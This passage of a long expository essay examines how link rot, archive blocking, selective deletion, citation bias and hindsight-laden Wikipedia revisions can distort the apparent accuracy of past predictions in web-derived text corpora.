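Link rot can still affect how many times a page appears. FineWeb's builders removed duplicates within each snapshot but not between snapshots, so a page that stayed online for ten years may appear many times and a page that lasted one year only once or twice. Suppose every prediction is in the corpus, but those that came true stayed online twice as long and so have twice as many copies. If 30% of the predictions came true, they would make up 46% of the copies.

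Datasets built from one snapshot, such as C4, are more exposed to link rot. A forecast from 2013 had to stay online for about six years to be included in C4, and 26% of the 2017 pages in the Pew study were gone after six years.

The same problem affects research that uses a recent crawl to study the past. In *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, Thompson (2024) proposes using the date each page last changed to trace the web's history from a single snapshot. This avoids processing many snapshots of about 75 terabytes each, but the only old pages in a recent snapshot are those that survived.

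A developer who starts with a list of links and downloads the pages later also misses any that have gone offline in the meantime. Link rot affects tools that search only the live web the most. A model using one might have learned from a failed forecast in training but be unable to find the page when a user asks for the source.

Old snapshots preserve a page only if a crawler copied it while it was online. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) examines 15 crawls of German university websites, made about twice a year. It estimates that, on average, a crawl captured 46% of the pages it could have reached, and that about 27% of addresses turned over each year. Those crawls stopped after about 100 million records, so the 46% does not apply directly to Common Crawl. But any crawler has few chances to copy a page that is online for only a few months.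 The samples that the Pew team and Garg and colleagues used also lack pages that disappeared before a crawler first visited, so both studies probably understate the loss of short-lived pages.

Even a captured page may be incomplete. Until March 2025, Common Crawl cut off files at about one megabyte, which could remove a forecast near the end of a long report.

### Blocking of archives and crawlers

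Since 2025, more website owners have stopped archives from copying their pages. Reddit barred the Wayback Machine that year, as Lozo (2026) reports in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*. Many newspapers have also restricted it, because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive without paying.

Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, examined news sites' robots.txt files, where owners list unwanted crawlers. In January 2026 they found 241 sites that disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Internet Archive, about 80% of them owned by the newspaper chain USA Today Co. By May they had found 382, including 342 local outlets. heise online's *Fighting AI training* also names El País and Le Monde.

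These counts are an imprecise measure of how many sites the Archive can no longer copy. Between January and May, Deck and Tameez added more sites and more crawler names to their search, so part of the increase may reflect blocks that already existed. They also counted sites that disallowed a crawler name the Wayback Machine does not use, according to its director. A robots.txt file is only a request, but some publishers have gone further. According to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*, the *New York Times* introduced what the director called a "hard block" in late 2025.

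Most older copies should remain. Fines Schlumberger (2026) explains in *L’enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l’IA* that since 2017, changing robots.txt has not been enough to remove pages already in the Wayback Machine, and the owner has to ask for their removal. The new blocks therefore mainly affect later articles, such as a 2026 forecast of the economy in 2030.

Site owners are also restricting AI crawlers directly. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and *Time* now block them by default and admit only approved ones. Common Crawl has received legal requests from publishers to leave out their sites, and publishes a list of them. Its crawls have also shrunk. The July 2025 crawl contained 2.42 billion pages from 47.6 million hosts (individual web servers' names), according to *July 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2025).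 The August 2026 crawl contained 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. Neither announcement gives a reason, so these figures don't show that blocking caused the decline.

Blocking an archive from a whole website does not itself favour correct predictions, but it can make later losses matter more. Suppose that 20% of a newspaper's vindicated predictions and 50% of its failed ones eventually disappear from its site, through link rot or because the newspaper removes them. Without an archive, r is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and a true hit rate of 30% looks like 41%. If an archive had copied 60% of the predictions soon after publication, 92% of the vindicated ones and 80% of the failed ones would survive somewhere. The ratio would fall to 1.15 and the apparent hit rate to 33%. Blocking the archive would return them to 1.6 and 41%.

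When a newspaper blocks crawlers, its predictions can still enter a corpus through other websites that quote them. If reporters quote the newspaper's successes more often than its failures, the corpus could contain too many successes. A developer with an approved crawler might avoid this problem by copying the original articles early, but outsiders could not use a public archive to check what that developer's corpus contained.

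## Deletion and revision of failed predictions

Link rot often removes pages regardless of whether their forecasts came true, but an author can wait to see the outcome before choosing which forecasts to delete. Detecting these deletions requires an earlier copy of the record, which few researchers have had. The clearest cases come from finance, where prices soon show whether a forecast was right.

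### Deleted tweets about the euro

In *Forex trading and Twitter*, Mozetič, Gabrovšek and Kralj Novak (2018) studied almost 15 million tweets about the euro and the dollar from January 2014 to December 2016. Their data supplier had saved the tweets in near real time, so the researchers could check later which ones still existed. Users had deleted 689,658, or 4.7%. Finance students labelled 44,000 tweets as leaning towards buying, selling or holding euros, and a program trained on these labels classified the rest with about 81% accuracy.

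A trader could cheat by posting two tweets, one predicting that the euro will rise and the other that it will fall, and later deleting the wrong one. Anyone who then reads the account would see a perfect record, although half of the predictions failed.

Mozetič and colleagues examined 189 trading companies whose accounts were still active. They had deleted 3,741 tweets in total, but 76% of the companies had deleted less than 1% of their tweets or none.

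| Share of its tweets that the company deleted | Number of companies |
|---|---|
| None | 68 |
| Some, but less than 1% | 76 |
| 1% to 5% | 33 |
| 10% to 40% | 8 |
| All its currency tweets | 4 |

Many of the deletions had nothing to do with failed forecasts. They included 406 retweets, which usually disappear because someone deleted the original, and 122 tweets that companies reposted with a typo corrected. One company deleted the same advertisement for easy and safe profit 46 times. Deleting and reposting a tweet puts it in front of followers again but leaves only one copy on the company's page. The researchers searched for trading words such as "bullish", checked the results by hand, and found 746 recommendations, about a fifth of all the deleted tweets.

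They did not report how many of the 746 had been wrong, but they checked one unnamed company that had posted more than 500 tweets and deleted between 10% and 40% of them. The deleted tweets included 11 recommendations, all of which would have lost an investor money. If the company deleted recommendations without regard to outcome, the chance of all 11 being bad would be one in 2,048 if half of its recommendations were bad, and about 9% if 80% were. They did not report how the company's remaining recommendations turned out, so there is no way to calculate a survival ratio even for this account.

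The researchers also tested whether deleting tweets made Twitter users as a whole look better at predicting the euro. They took about 750 announcements by central banks and governments and labeled each one "buy", "hold" or "sell" based on tweets from the following hour. They measured how far the euro moved over the next day, after subtracting its earlier trend. Trading companies' tweets had some predictive value, with a return of around 0.1% after "buy" events. Removing the deleted tweets did not improve returns for either companies or individual traders.

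This test could easily miss selective deletion. It pooled tweets from many accounts, so a few missing tweets would rarely change an announcement's label, and it ignored tweets posted at other times. But few tweets were deleted, which limits how large the effect could have been. Trading companies deleted about 2.4% of their buy and sell tweets. Even if half of all their buy and sell tweets had been wrong, and every deleted one was wrong, the apparent hit rate would rise only from 50% to 51%, and r would be 1.05. Individual traders deleted about 5%, which under the same extreme assumption would give a hit rate of 53% and an r of 1.11.

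The deleted tweets also don't seem to be mostly failed calls. Companies deleted buy, sell and hold tweets at almost the same rate, and individual traders deleted hold tweets more often than buy or sell tweets. The euro mostly fell during these years, so advice to buy it was probably wrong more often than advice to sell. Yet individual traders deleted a smaller share of their buy tweets (4.1%) than of their sell tweets (5.5%). This comparison is rough, because many of the tweets concerned movements over hours or days.

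At least one company probably hid its failures, but deletion can't have improved the overall record by much. The effect on a single account could be far larger. If a company got half its calls right and deleted 40% of its calls, all of them wrong, its apparent hit rate would be 83%. Deletion might therefore badly mislead a customer choosing an adviser, even though it makes little difference to a collection of thousands of accounts.

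### Changes to a database of analysts' recommendations

I/B/E/S is a commercial database of brokerage analysts' stock recommendations and earnings forecasts. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) compared seven copies of the database's recommendations file, downloaded between 2000 and 2007. A recommendation from 1995 should be the same in every copy, but between 1.6% and 21.7% of the records changed from one download to the next, with the most changes between the 2004 and 2005 copies. The table gives the totals across all the downloads and the explanations from Thomson Financial, which sold the data.

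| Change | Number of records | Thomson's main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation disappeared | 131,413 | Clerical errors, and removal of records included by mistake |
| Recommendation appeared in a later copy | 74,214 | Restoration of lost records, and mistaken inclusion of others |
| Analyst's name disappeared | about 23,800 | Errors while reorganising the list of which analyst covered which company |
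| Recommendation changed, for example from "buy" to "hold" | 15,828 | Brokers asked to convert old ratings to a new scale |

An early draft of the study reported that the missing names were concentrated among the worst-performing recommendations, according to Zachar's (2006) blog post *Data Shenanigans*. That pattern would fit analysts hiding their failures. Thomson later explained that the names had gone missing while it was reconciling two databases. Thomson was responsible for the errors, but its explanation was specific enough to lead it to restore the names.

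Thomson explained how a small clerical error could make thousands of recommendations disappear. Its database used a table to translate each broker's wording into a five-point scale. If a broker switched from "market perform" to "mkt. performer", a clerk might overwrite the old phrase in the table. The next time Thomson produced the file, the software could not translate the broker's old "market perform" ratings and left them out. In September 2001, one broker lost all 1,716 of its recommendations at that level, and Thomson restored them in November 2002. Separately, Thomson mistakenly included recommendations from eight quantitative research groups in 2003–2004 and later removed them.

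Ljungqvist and colleagues found that, in every copy, these changes were more likely to affect bold recommendations, meaning those far from the average view. To test the effect on apparent performance, they used the 2007 copy, with the brokers' rating conversions undone, as their standard. In the 2004 copy, shares rose by an average of 2.30% in the three days around an upgrade, compared with 3.02% in the corrected data, so the errors in the 2004 copy made analysts' advice look less valuable than it was.

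Other tests erred in the opposite direction. The researchers ranked analysts by how well their recommendations had done over six months, then compared the top and bottom fifths over the next six. The gap, a measure of lasting skill, was 20.5% too large in the 2002 copy and 7.5% too large in the 2004 copy. The faulty 2004 copy therefore understated the average value of upgrades and exaggerated how consistently some analysts beat others.

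Changes to the I/B/E/S database more clearly made past earnings forecasts look better. For the same historical period, the 2015 version contained more accurate and less biased annual earnings forecasts than the 2009 version. About 12% of the 1.97 million forecasts in the 2009 version were missing from the 2015 version, which also added 118,142 forecasts and gave different values for another 17,227. These differences changed the measured effects of an analyst's experience and a brokerage's size on forecast accuracy by more than 30%. The typical error was also smaller in the 2015 version for quarterly earnings and annual sales forecasts, but it was larger for annual cash flow forecasts.

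Eight brokerages that were new to the database since its 2009 version supplied 56% of the added forecasts. The 12 brokerages that had left accounted for only 7% of the forecasts that disappeared. Forecasts about companies that later left the stock market were less likely than others to have changed, so company failures don't explain the changes. The remaining brokerages may have withdrawn or revised some of their own old forecasts. Outsiders can't easily check, because the vendor's release notes do not name the new brokerages and customers cannot obtain the deleted forecasts.

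A record of predictions can come to look more accurate without anyone trying to deceive its readers. Suppose a database holds 1,000 predictions, half of them correct. One broker leaves and withdraws its 100 predictions, of which 30 were correct. Another joins and adds 100 old predictions, of which 70 were correct. The hit rate rises from 50% to 54%, although neither broker singled out its failures and every remaining prediction is genuine. The same could happen if a magazine removed one columnist's archive and bought that of a more accurate columnist.

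Restating old ratings can also mislead. If a broker replaces its five-point scale with buy, hold and sell, it may ask the database to convert its old recommendations to the new scale. Customers can then compare the two periods more easily, but the database no longer shows what investors read at the time.

The recommendations file became much more stable after Thomson's repairs. Between its 2008 and 2015 versions, only 0.25% of the recommendations disappeared and 0.07% changed, although additions came to 4.38%. The earnings forecasts have since lost many analysts' names. *Stressed by IBES anonymization?*, a summary of a 2023 paper by Law, reports that the vendor began removing names from forecasts for non-US companies in 2017, earlier than it had disclosed. By August 2021 this affected 21% of annual forecasts for those companies, according to *good bye ibes*, an explainer on the same paper.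 Removing names does not change the overall hit rate, but it prevents readers from tracing a series of failures to one analyst.

Comparing two versions of a database can also make entries look deleted when they were not. *How to match IBES vintage without the landmines?* warns that matching entries by details that may change, rather than by a stable identifier, produces millions of spurious mismatches. A study of web pages would face the same problem if a site had moved its articles or corrected their titles.

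### Why people delete posts

Research on ordinary deletion helps show how often people might delete posts because a prediction failed. Petrović, Osborne and Lavrenko (2013), in *I Wish I Didn't Say That!*, collected 75 million tweets from January 2012, of which 2.4 million had disappeared by the end of February. They checked the accounts that had posted 200,000 of the missing tweets. In 85% of cases the account was still public, so the user had probably deleted the tweet by hand. Most of the others came from accounts that had become private. The user's identity was the most useful of the information the researchers used to predict deletion, because some people delete tweets constantly and others almost never do.

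One of their examples resembles a failed prediction. A false report that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had fled the country spread quickly through retweets, and many users deleted their retweets once the report was clearly untrue. But people also deleted tweets that revealed an email address or contained a remark they presumably regretted.

Bhattacharya, Ghosh and Ganguly (2022), in *Analyzing Regrettable Communications on Twitter*, note that an earlier study found typos and rewording were the main cause of deletion. They tried to exclude such cases from their data, then showed people 100 deleted tweets and 100 still online. The readers thought 16 of the deleted tweets looked regrettable, compared with 6 of those still online. The text of the other 84 deleted tweets gave outsiders no obvious reason for the deletion. A forecast that later failed could be among them, because it would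 have looked sensible when the author posted it.

Some users delete tweets in bulk. Torres-Lugo, Pote and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions*, examined about 1.2 billion deletions over 30 days in 2021, by accounts that removed at least ten tweets in a day. On a typical day, half of these accounts removed no more than 16 tweets, but a few removed thousands, probably with special software. Clearing an entire account removes correct and failed forecasts alike, so the person's hit rate becomes unknown rather than skewed. The wider record could still be skewed if poor forecasters clear their accounts more often than good ones.

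Platforms also remove posts against their authors' wishes. In *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (2023), Elmas tried in October 2021 to retrieve a random sample of 3.5 million tweets from 2020, and 61% were still available. Account suspensions were the main cause of loss across the topics in the study. Only 15% of tweets about QAnon, a conspiracy theory, remained after Twitter suspended 70,000 accounts that had promoted it. If suspended users made worse predictions than other people, these suspensions would have raised the share of correct predictions among the surviving tweets. Elmas measured changes in political leaning and harmful content, but not in accuracy.

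The best evidence that people delete posts after others publicly correct them comes from Community Notes, a system on X in which users write notes correcting posts. A note appears under a post only if the note's helpfulness score reaches 0.4. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) compared posts on either side of this threshold, where the notes should be of similar quality. Displaying a note roughly doubled the odds that the poster would delete the misleading post.

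Doubling the odds of deletion changes the record only slightly if deletion is rare. Suppose authors delete 5% of their correct predictions, and the odds of deletion are twice as high for failed ones. They would then delete about 10% of the failures, which gives an r of about 1.05 and makes a true hit rate of 30% look like 31%. If they deleted 20% of their correct predictions, the same doubling would lead them to delete a third of the failures, raising r to 1.2 and the apparent hit rate to 34%.

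Most failed forecasts probably never receive such a prominent correction. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) found that only 11.3% of the notes users proposed ever appeared, on average 15.5 hours after the post. To correct a ten-year forecast, someone would have to remember it, find it and challenge it long after most readers had lost interest. People who delete a post don't necessarily become more careful, either. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, tracked 19,854 accounts and found no overall fall in misleading posts over the four weeks after a correction.

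### Pundits, technologists and scientists

Currency traders have unusually strong reasons to hide their failed predictions. Customers may pay for a trader's advice because of a good record, and they can soon check the advice against a price chart. A pundit who says a government is "in trouble" can usually argue about what that meant, so he or she may not need to delete the statement.

Even in finance, a poor record may not drive followers away. Schürhoff, in *Finfluencers*, analysed tweets on a stock-picking platform and found that most financial influencers had no skill or negative skill. The worst group made up 56% of the total, and following their advice lost about 2.3% a month relative to a benchmark. Yet influencers with little or negative skill had more followers than the skilled ones. If audiences don't check old recommendations, influencers gain little by deleting the bad ones. Some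 can't delete them at all. NUS IREUS's *The rise of finfluencers and social implications* describes a trading platform that keeps users' histories visible even after they leave.

An influencer can also avoid a bad record by staying silent. *Talking to Digital Twins* (2026) points out that influencers choose when to post and what to reveal, so their posts are an incomplete record of their beliefs. Its researchers tried to fill the gaps by building AI imitations of influencers and asking the imitations the same questions every day. The answers are guesses about what the influencers believed, so they can't replace predictions the influencers never made publicly.

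A professional forecaster's failures can damage the reputation of the whole field as well as their own. In interviews for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), one forecaster recalled how a newspaper writer had disparaged the forecasting industry after oil price forecasts went badly wrong in 2014. Another said that the many wrong forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic made it easy to portray forecasting as useless. This risk to reputation gives forecasters a motive to hide failed predictions, but also gives critics a motive to keep citing them.

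Whether a failed prediction gets deleted probably depends more on where it appeared than on the author's profession. Scientists cannot usually withdraw a journal article just because its forecast failed, and a newspaper columnist normally needs the publisher to remove an old column. A technologist can delete a post from a personal blog in seconds, and a trader can do the same with a tweet. But if the forecast was about the next 20 years, the author may have forgotten the post by the time it fails. Researchers do not seem to have compared how often any of these groups delete failed and correct predictions. The finance results therefore give reason to suspect selective deletion elsewhere, but no basis for estimating r.

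Public figures also risk drawing attention to a failed prediction by trying to remove it. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (2026) describes users saving posts as pictures because they expect the authors to delete them. An embarrassing forecast could survive this way and spread more widely than before. But a corpus built only from web page text would not contain the words in the picture unless someone had also typed them out.

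## Selective citation and accounts written after the outcome

Link rot and deletion remove predictions from the record, but people also add to it once they know what happened. Some quote old forecasts, which puts new copies on other websites. Others write about how the event came about and choose which earlier facts and warnings to include. Either practice could make an event look more foreseeable than it was, even if every original prediction were still online.

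### Citation bias in science

No published study appears to have counted how often people quote correct and failed forecasts. The nearest measurements come from science, because databases list which papers cite which. Citation bias means choosing which papers to cite by their results. In *Scientific citations favor positive results*, Duyx, Urlings and colleagues gathered 52 studies of this bias across the sciences. According to the James Lind Library's *Citation bias*, they found that papers with statistically significant results (ones that chance alone would rarely produce) received 1.6 times as many citations as other papers, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.8. Their estimates for positive results in general ranged from about 1.3 to 3.7. Their search missed at least two earlier papers with "reference bias" in their titles.

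If writers were 1.6 times as likely to quote a correct forecast as an incorrect one, a true hit rate of 30% would look like 41% among the forecasts they quote. If they were 3.7 times as likely, it would look like 61%.

Some of the gap in citations may come from visibility rather than favouritism. Significant results tend to appear in more prominent journals, where other scientists are more likely to see them. A column in a national newspaper has a similar advantage over a post on an obscure blog, whether or not the column's forecast is right.

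Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced citations of the claim that beta amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, damages the muscles of people with a rare muscle disorder. Greenberg mapped 242 papers and the 675 citations between them that concerned this claim. Of the citations to laboratory data on the claim, 94% went to four papers whose data supported it and 6% went to six papers whose data went against it. On average, each supporting paper received more than 20 times as many of these citations as each opposing paper. This shows how extreme citation bias can get, but a study of one claim in one specialty can't establish how common such extreme bias is.

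Greenberg also found that authors turned a hypothesis into a fact just by citing it as one. As a remedy, *Micropublications* proposes a format in which authors link each claim to its evidence. Later accounts can overstate forecasts in the same way. A columnist might write in 2006 that house prices could fall, and a profile in 2010 might say that the columnist predicted the crash. The original column may still be online, but the web record now also includes a successful prediction that the columnist never made.

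Drug trials show how much such rewording can matter. *Can you trust the published literature?* illustrates how biases add up in antidepressant research, using a study by de Vries and colleagues (2018) of 105 trials, 53 of them positive. All but one of the positive trials reached a journal, but only 25 of the 52 negative ones did, which alone would raise the apparent share of positive trials from 50% to 68%. Ten of those 25 negative trials appeared in print as positive because their authors changed which results they presented as the main ones, raising the apparent share to 81%. Positive trials also received about three times as many citations as negative ones.

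### Citations of findings that later failed

A positive result may be false, so it is not equivalent to a correct prediction. A closer parallel to a failed prediction is a finthat fails to replicate, meaning that other researchers repeat the study and do not get the same result. Three projects repeated studies from leading journals. *Pandora's Box* recounts that 39% of the psychology studies replicated, as did 61% of 18 economics studies and 62% of 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science*.

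Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, found that the original papers that failed to replicate had received more citations than those that replicated, and the gap did not change after the replication projects published their results. Only 12% of the later citations of failed findings mentioned the failure. Experts had predicted fairly well which studies would replicate, so the extra citations cannot be explained only by the failures being impossible to foresee.

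The university's press release, which Lab Manager published as *Research That Is Less Likely to Be True Is Cited More*, attributes the extra citations to the papers' interesting findings. It describes the papers as cited "153 times more", which should be read as 153 more citations per paper, not 153 times as many.

Later evidence suggests that scientists do react to failed replications, but only slightly. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) studied 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. It estimated that a published failure was associated with an average fall of 14% in citations, and that the fall grew over time.

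A 14% fall in citations to failed findings could leave the record skewed in either direction. If failed and successful findings had equal numbers of citations beforehand, the successful ones would end up with 1 / 0.86, or 1.16, times as many. The same ratio applied to predictions would make a true hit rate of 30% look like 33%. But if the failed findings began with twice as many citations as the successful ones, they would still have 1.72 times as many after the fall, and a 30% hit rate would look like 20%.

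The findings on citation bias and replication are compatible, because scientists seem to prefer papers that report striking effects, and those effects are less likely to be real. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* takes the more neutral view that citations do not predict whether a finding replicates. None of these results supports the idea that people mainly cite what turns out to be true. If the same holds for forecasts, people will quote the bold ones whether or not they came true.

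The record of forecasts might favour correct ones more than the scientific literature favours findings that replicate. A reader can easily miss a failed replication in a specialist journal, but most readers know who won last year's election. Writers therefore have less excuse for quoting a failed forecast to support an argument.

### Famous pundits and famous mistakes

Experts do not seem to become famous by forecasting accurately. For *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock (2005) collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. The experts the media consulted most tended to be more overconfident and less accurate than their obscure colleagues. Tetlock's explanation was that journalists like experts who tell a simple story with confidence, and that such experts make worse forecasts than those who weigh many considerations and hedge.

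If websites copied every forecast in proportion to its author's fame, this pattern would push the survival ratio r below 1. But writers may choose which of a famous person's forecasts to cite. Suppose an economist predicts a recession every year for ten years, and one arrives only in the tenth. Profiles then introduce her as the economist who predicted the recession. Her hit rate was 10%, but a reader who sees only the profiles would think it was 100%.

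Writers also collect and repeat spectacularly wrong predictions. Irving Fisher, a leading American economist, said in October 1929 that share prices had reached what looked like a permanently high plateau, shortly before the market crashed. Robert Metcalfe, one of the inventors of the Ethernet networking system, predicted in a column that the internet would collapse in 1996. It didn't, and in 1997 he blended a copy of the column and ate it in front of an audience. Cerf and Navasky filled a book, *The Experts Speak* (1984), with mistakes by authorities.

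People have attributed failed predictions to experts who may never have made them. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, is supposed to have said that the world had a market for about five computers, but there is no good evidence that he did. Inventing such failures makes the past look harder to foresee than it was.

A record that keeps both famous mistakes and famous successes is still unrepresentative, because both differ from ordinary predictions. Most forecasters make dull predictions, for example that the government will probably survive the year or that prices will rise about as fast as before, and people rarely quote them afterwards even when they are right.

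Suppose people make 1,000 predictions, of which 900 are routine and 100 are bold. Of these, 720 routine predictions and 10 bold ones come true. The apparent hit rate then depends on which predictions people keep.

| Predictions in the record | Correct | Failed | Apparent hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 730 | 270 | 73% |
| All the bold ones | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 10 famous successes and 10 famous failures | 10 | 10 | 50% |
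| 10 famous successes only | 10 | 0 | 100% |

A reader who finds only the successes will conclude that forecasting is easy. Adding ten failures lowers the apparent success rate to 50%, but this only reflects how many failures the collectors chose. Adding the remaining 80 bold failures would lower it to 10%, even further from the true 73%, because only including the routine predictions could correct it.

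The mixed record also gives a false picture of uncertainty. Most of its forecasts are confident, and each proved either clearly right or clearly wrong. It leaves out people who sensibly gave the eventual outcome a 40% chance. A reader might conclude that the signs were clear and that only fools missed them. A record with only successes would instead suggest that most people could foresee events.

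A different reader might conclude that confident experts are useless. Suppose 1,000 calibrated forecasts each gave an event a 90% chance, and 900 of the events happened. If collectors keep 50 successes and 50 failures, events given a 90% chance appear to have happened only half the time. Successes are then kept at one ninth the rate of failures, so r is one ninth.

The share of famous cases in the record of forecasts is unknown, but attention to scientific papers is very uneven. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that nearly 40% of psychology articles receive no more than five citations within three years, and only 1.3% receive more than 50. If attention to forecasts is similarly uneven, a few famous cases could account for much of what people write about past predictions. Nobody has counted whether those cases are mostly successes or mostly failures, so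 the direction of this part of the skew is unknown.

### Wikipedia articles before and after an event

Quotation affects which predictions people see. Later accounts can also make an event look more foreseeable without mentioning any prediction, by describing the situation beforehand in a way that points towards the outcome. Wikipedia saves every version of its articles, so researchers can look for this by comparing what an article said the day before an event with what it said two months later.

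Von der Beck's dissertation *I knew it all along* (2018) includes a set of such studies by Oeberst, von der Beck and three co-authors. They chose 33 events in six categories: elections, official decisions, personal decisions, disasters, sports events and scientific discoveries. For each event they took three versions of a German Wikipedia article: the last one before the event, the first one that reported it, and the one online eight weeks later. Ten people rated each of the 99 versions on a five-point scale for how strongly it suggested that a particular event would happen.

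Most of the articles showed no hindsight bias, and in five of the six categories the ratings did not differ significantly between versions. Only the articles about disasters became more suggestive of what had happened. For these articles, the change of version accounted for 54% of the variation in ratings that remained after allowing for differences between events. The dissertation's example is the article on the Fukushima nuclear power plant in Japan, where an earthquake and tsunami caused a nuclear disaster in March 2011.

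The increase appeared only in the version from eight weeks later. The first version to report a disaster was no more suggestive than the version before it, so mentioning the outcome was not enough. Authors apparently needed time to find and add explanations. The later version of the Fukushima article was suggestive mainly because it added information, such as the risks of that type of reactor, that people had known before the disaster but had not thought worth including.

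Authors hardly ever wrote that an event was "not surprising" or used similar phrases. Raters found an average of 0.68 such phrases per article before the events and 0.51 eight weeks after. A program that counted words about causes, certainty and related ideas did find a small rise across all the categories, from 3.15% to 3.49% of the text. This rise is weak evidence of hindsight bias, partly because the count included tentative words such as "maybe".

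The disaster result rests on only six events, and the other categories had five or six each. Samples this small could easily miss a modest bias in articles about elections or sport. The researchers could also use only events whose subject had an article beforehand, which excludes subjects that nobody had thought worth describing.

The raters may also have had hindsight bias themselves. Once they learned that a power station had exploded, they might have interpreted the same sentences as warnings. But they also learned who had won each election, and this did not raise their ratings of the election articles.

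Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues (2019), in *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias*, tested this objection using a state election. They asked some people about the outcome before and after the vote, and had others rate versions of the Wikipedia article from before and after it. The people showed hindsight bias, but the researchers found none in the articles, even after allowing for the raters' own bias. A Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence for the absence of an effect, gave substantial support for the articles having no bias. This strengthens the earlier finding on elections, although the study covers only one.

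Wikipedia's rules may explain the difference. Editors must use reliable sources, leave out their own theories and describe the significant viewpoints neutrally, so an editor who feels a result was obvious all along cannot simply say so. But the rules do not require editors to look for facts that pointed to a different outcome. An article can contain only true, neutral and well-sourced statements and still lean towards the outcome if its editors searched only for causes of what happened.

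### From the writer's bias to the reader's

The same researchers could not tell from old versions of Wikipedia articles what the editors had believed, so they had 176 people write articles in a laboratory to connect beliefs with text. Everyone read eleven invented newspaper cuttings about a dam in the Spanish Pyrenees, some reassuring and some worrying. Half also learned that the dam had collapsed in 1993. All participants had 35 to 40 minutes to write an article that followed Wikipedia's rules, alone or in groups of three.

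The participants who knew about the collapse showed ordinary hindsight bias, despite being asked to ignore what they knew. They put the probability of a collapse at 22% on average, compared with 7% among the others. Their articles were also rated more suggestive of a disaster, averaging 2.49 out of 5 compared with 1.92 for the others, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. The three raters did not know which group had written which article. Writing in a group made no difference.

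Writers who thought the collapse more likely tended to produce articles with higher ratings. Each additional point on the five-point scale went with a probability estimate about six percentage points higher. This supports the idea that writers passed on their own bias. However, the informed writers could also mention the collapse itself, which may have raised the ratings. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because real Wikipedia articles did not become more suggestive as soon as they reported a disaster.

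The researchers then tested the effect on readers, using a 2009 accident that killed 75 people at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric power station in Siberia. None of the 135 participants had heard of it. One group read general information about the power station, a second also learned of the accident and its immediate cause, and a third also read the Wikipedia article as it stood eight weeks after the accident. All participants estimated the chances of four possible events and rated how inevitable and how foreseeable the accident had been on scales from 1 to 5.

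| What participants read | Number of participants | Probability of the accident | Inevitability | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 53 | 17.5% | 2.36 | 1.96 |
| The same, and a report of the accident | 44 | 18.5% | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| The same, and the later Wikipedia article | 38 | 25.8% | 3.27 | 2.32 |

All three measures rose from group to group. Between the two groups that knew about the accident, the clearest effect of the article was on inevitability, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. The effect on probability was smaller (0.38) and could more easily be due to chance, as could the effect on foreseeability.

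An event can seem inevitable without seeming foreseeable. For example, a bridge with a hidden crack may be bound to collapse even though nobody could have foreseen it. The ratings of foreseeability matter more for judging how well people can forecast, and in this study they changed the least.

Readers' judgments changed more clearly in an experiment on Fukushima. Von der Beck and three colleagues asked 446 people in Germany, Japan, Singapore, Sweden, the United States and Vietnam to read the English Wikipedia article about the power plant, either as it stood just before the disaster or eight weeks after it. Readers of the later version rated the disaster 1.21 points more likely on an 11-point scale and 0.27 points more foreseeable on a 5-point scale. The two groups' ratings of inevitability did not differ. A second study, with 144 people in the United States and Vietnam, again found that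 the later article increased hindsight bias.

These experiments show that a later article can change the judgments of people who already know the outcome, but they do not separate the effect of the article's slant from the effect of the information in it. The later Fukushima article described real weaknesses that the earlier one had left out, and someone who learns of them may be right to think an accident more likely. To isolate the effect of slant, the researchers would have needed to give some readers an equally detailed article that also covered the reasons to expect no accident.

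The bias in new articles can be reduced. In a later experiment on writing about a disaster, an intervention against hindsight bias worked, judging by ratings from ten people who did not know which writers had received it.

A model's training corpus usually contains only one version of each Wikipedia article. If a disaster happened before the developer collected the text, that version will have been written after the disaster. An earlier version, such as a neutral description of a power station before its accident, stays in the article's edit history.

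### Which events people retell as foreseeable

The Wikipedia studies suggest that disasters are the events most likely to look foreseeable in later accounts. Von der Beck and her colleagues propose that this is because disasters are unexpected and harmful, so people badly want to know how they could have happened and whether somebody should have prevented them. The search for causes turns up warnings and defects, which make the disaster look likely. If people cannot find a convincing explanation, hindsight bias tends not to arise.

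Wikipedia articles about elections may leave less room for selective citation after the outcome. An article about a coming election may already describe the rival candidates and the polls, including evidence that favors the eventual loser. Before an accident at a power station, editors have little reason to discuss how the station might fail, so nearly everything they add on the subject afterwards suggests that an accident was likely.

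Other sudden and harmful events, such as financial crashes and terrorist attacks, share these features, but the studies did not examine them as separate categories. Newspapers, blogs and memoirs also do not follow Wikipedia's rules. Individuals show clear hindsight bias about elections, so articles expressing personal opinions about an election may well contain it, even though Wikipedia's articles do not.

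Nobody has established what happened to flight MH370, which disappeared in March 2014 with 239 people on board. Von der Beck found in two further studies that even for an unsolved disaster like this, a plausible guess about the cause is enough to produce a similar bias. People whose favoured explanation of an event had changed tended to report that they had held the new one all along. A commentator's later account of what they originally expected is therefore poor evidence of a prediction unless the original text survives.

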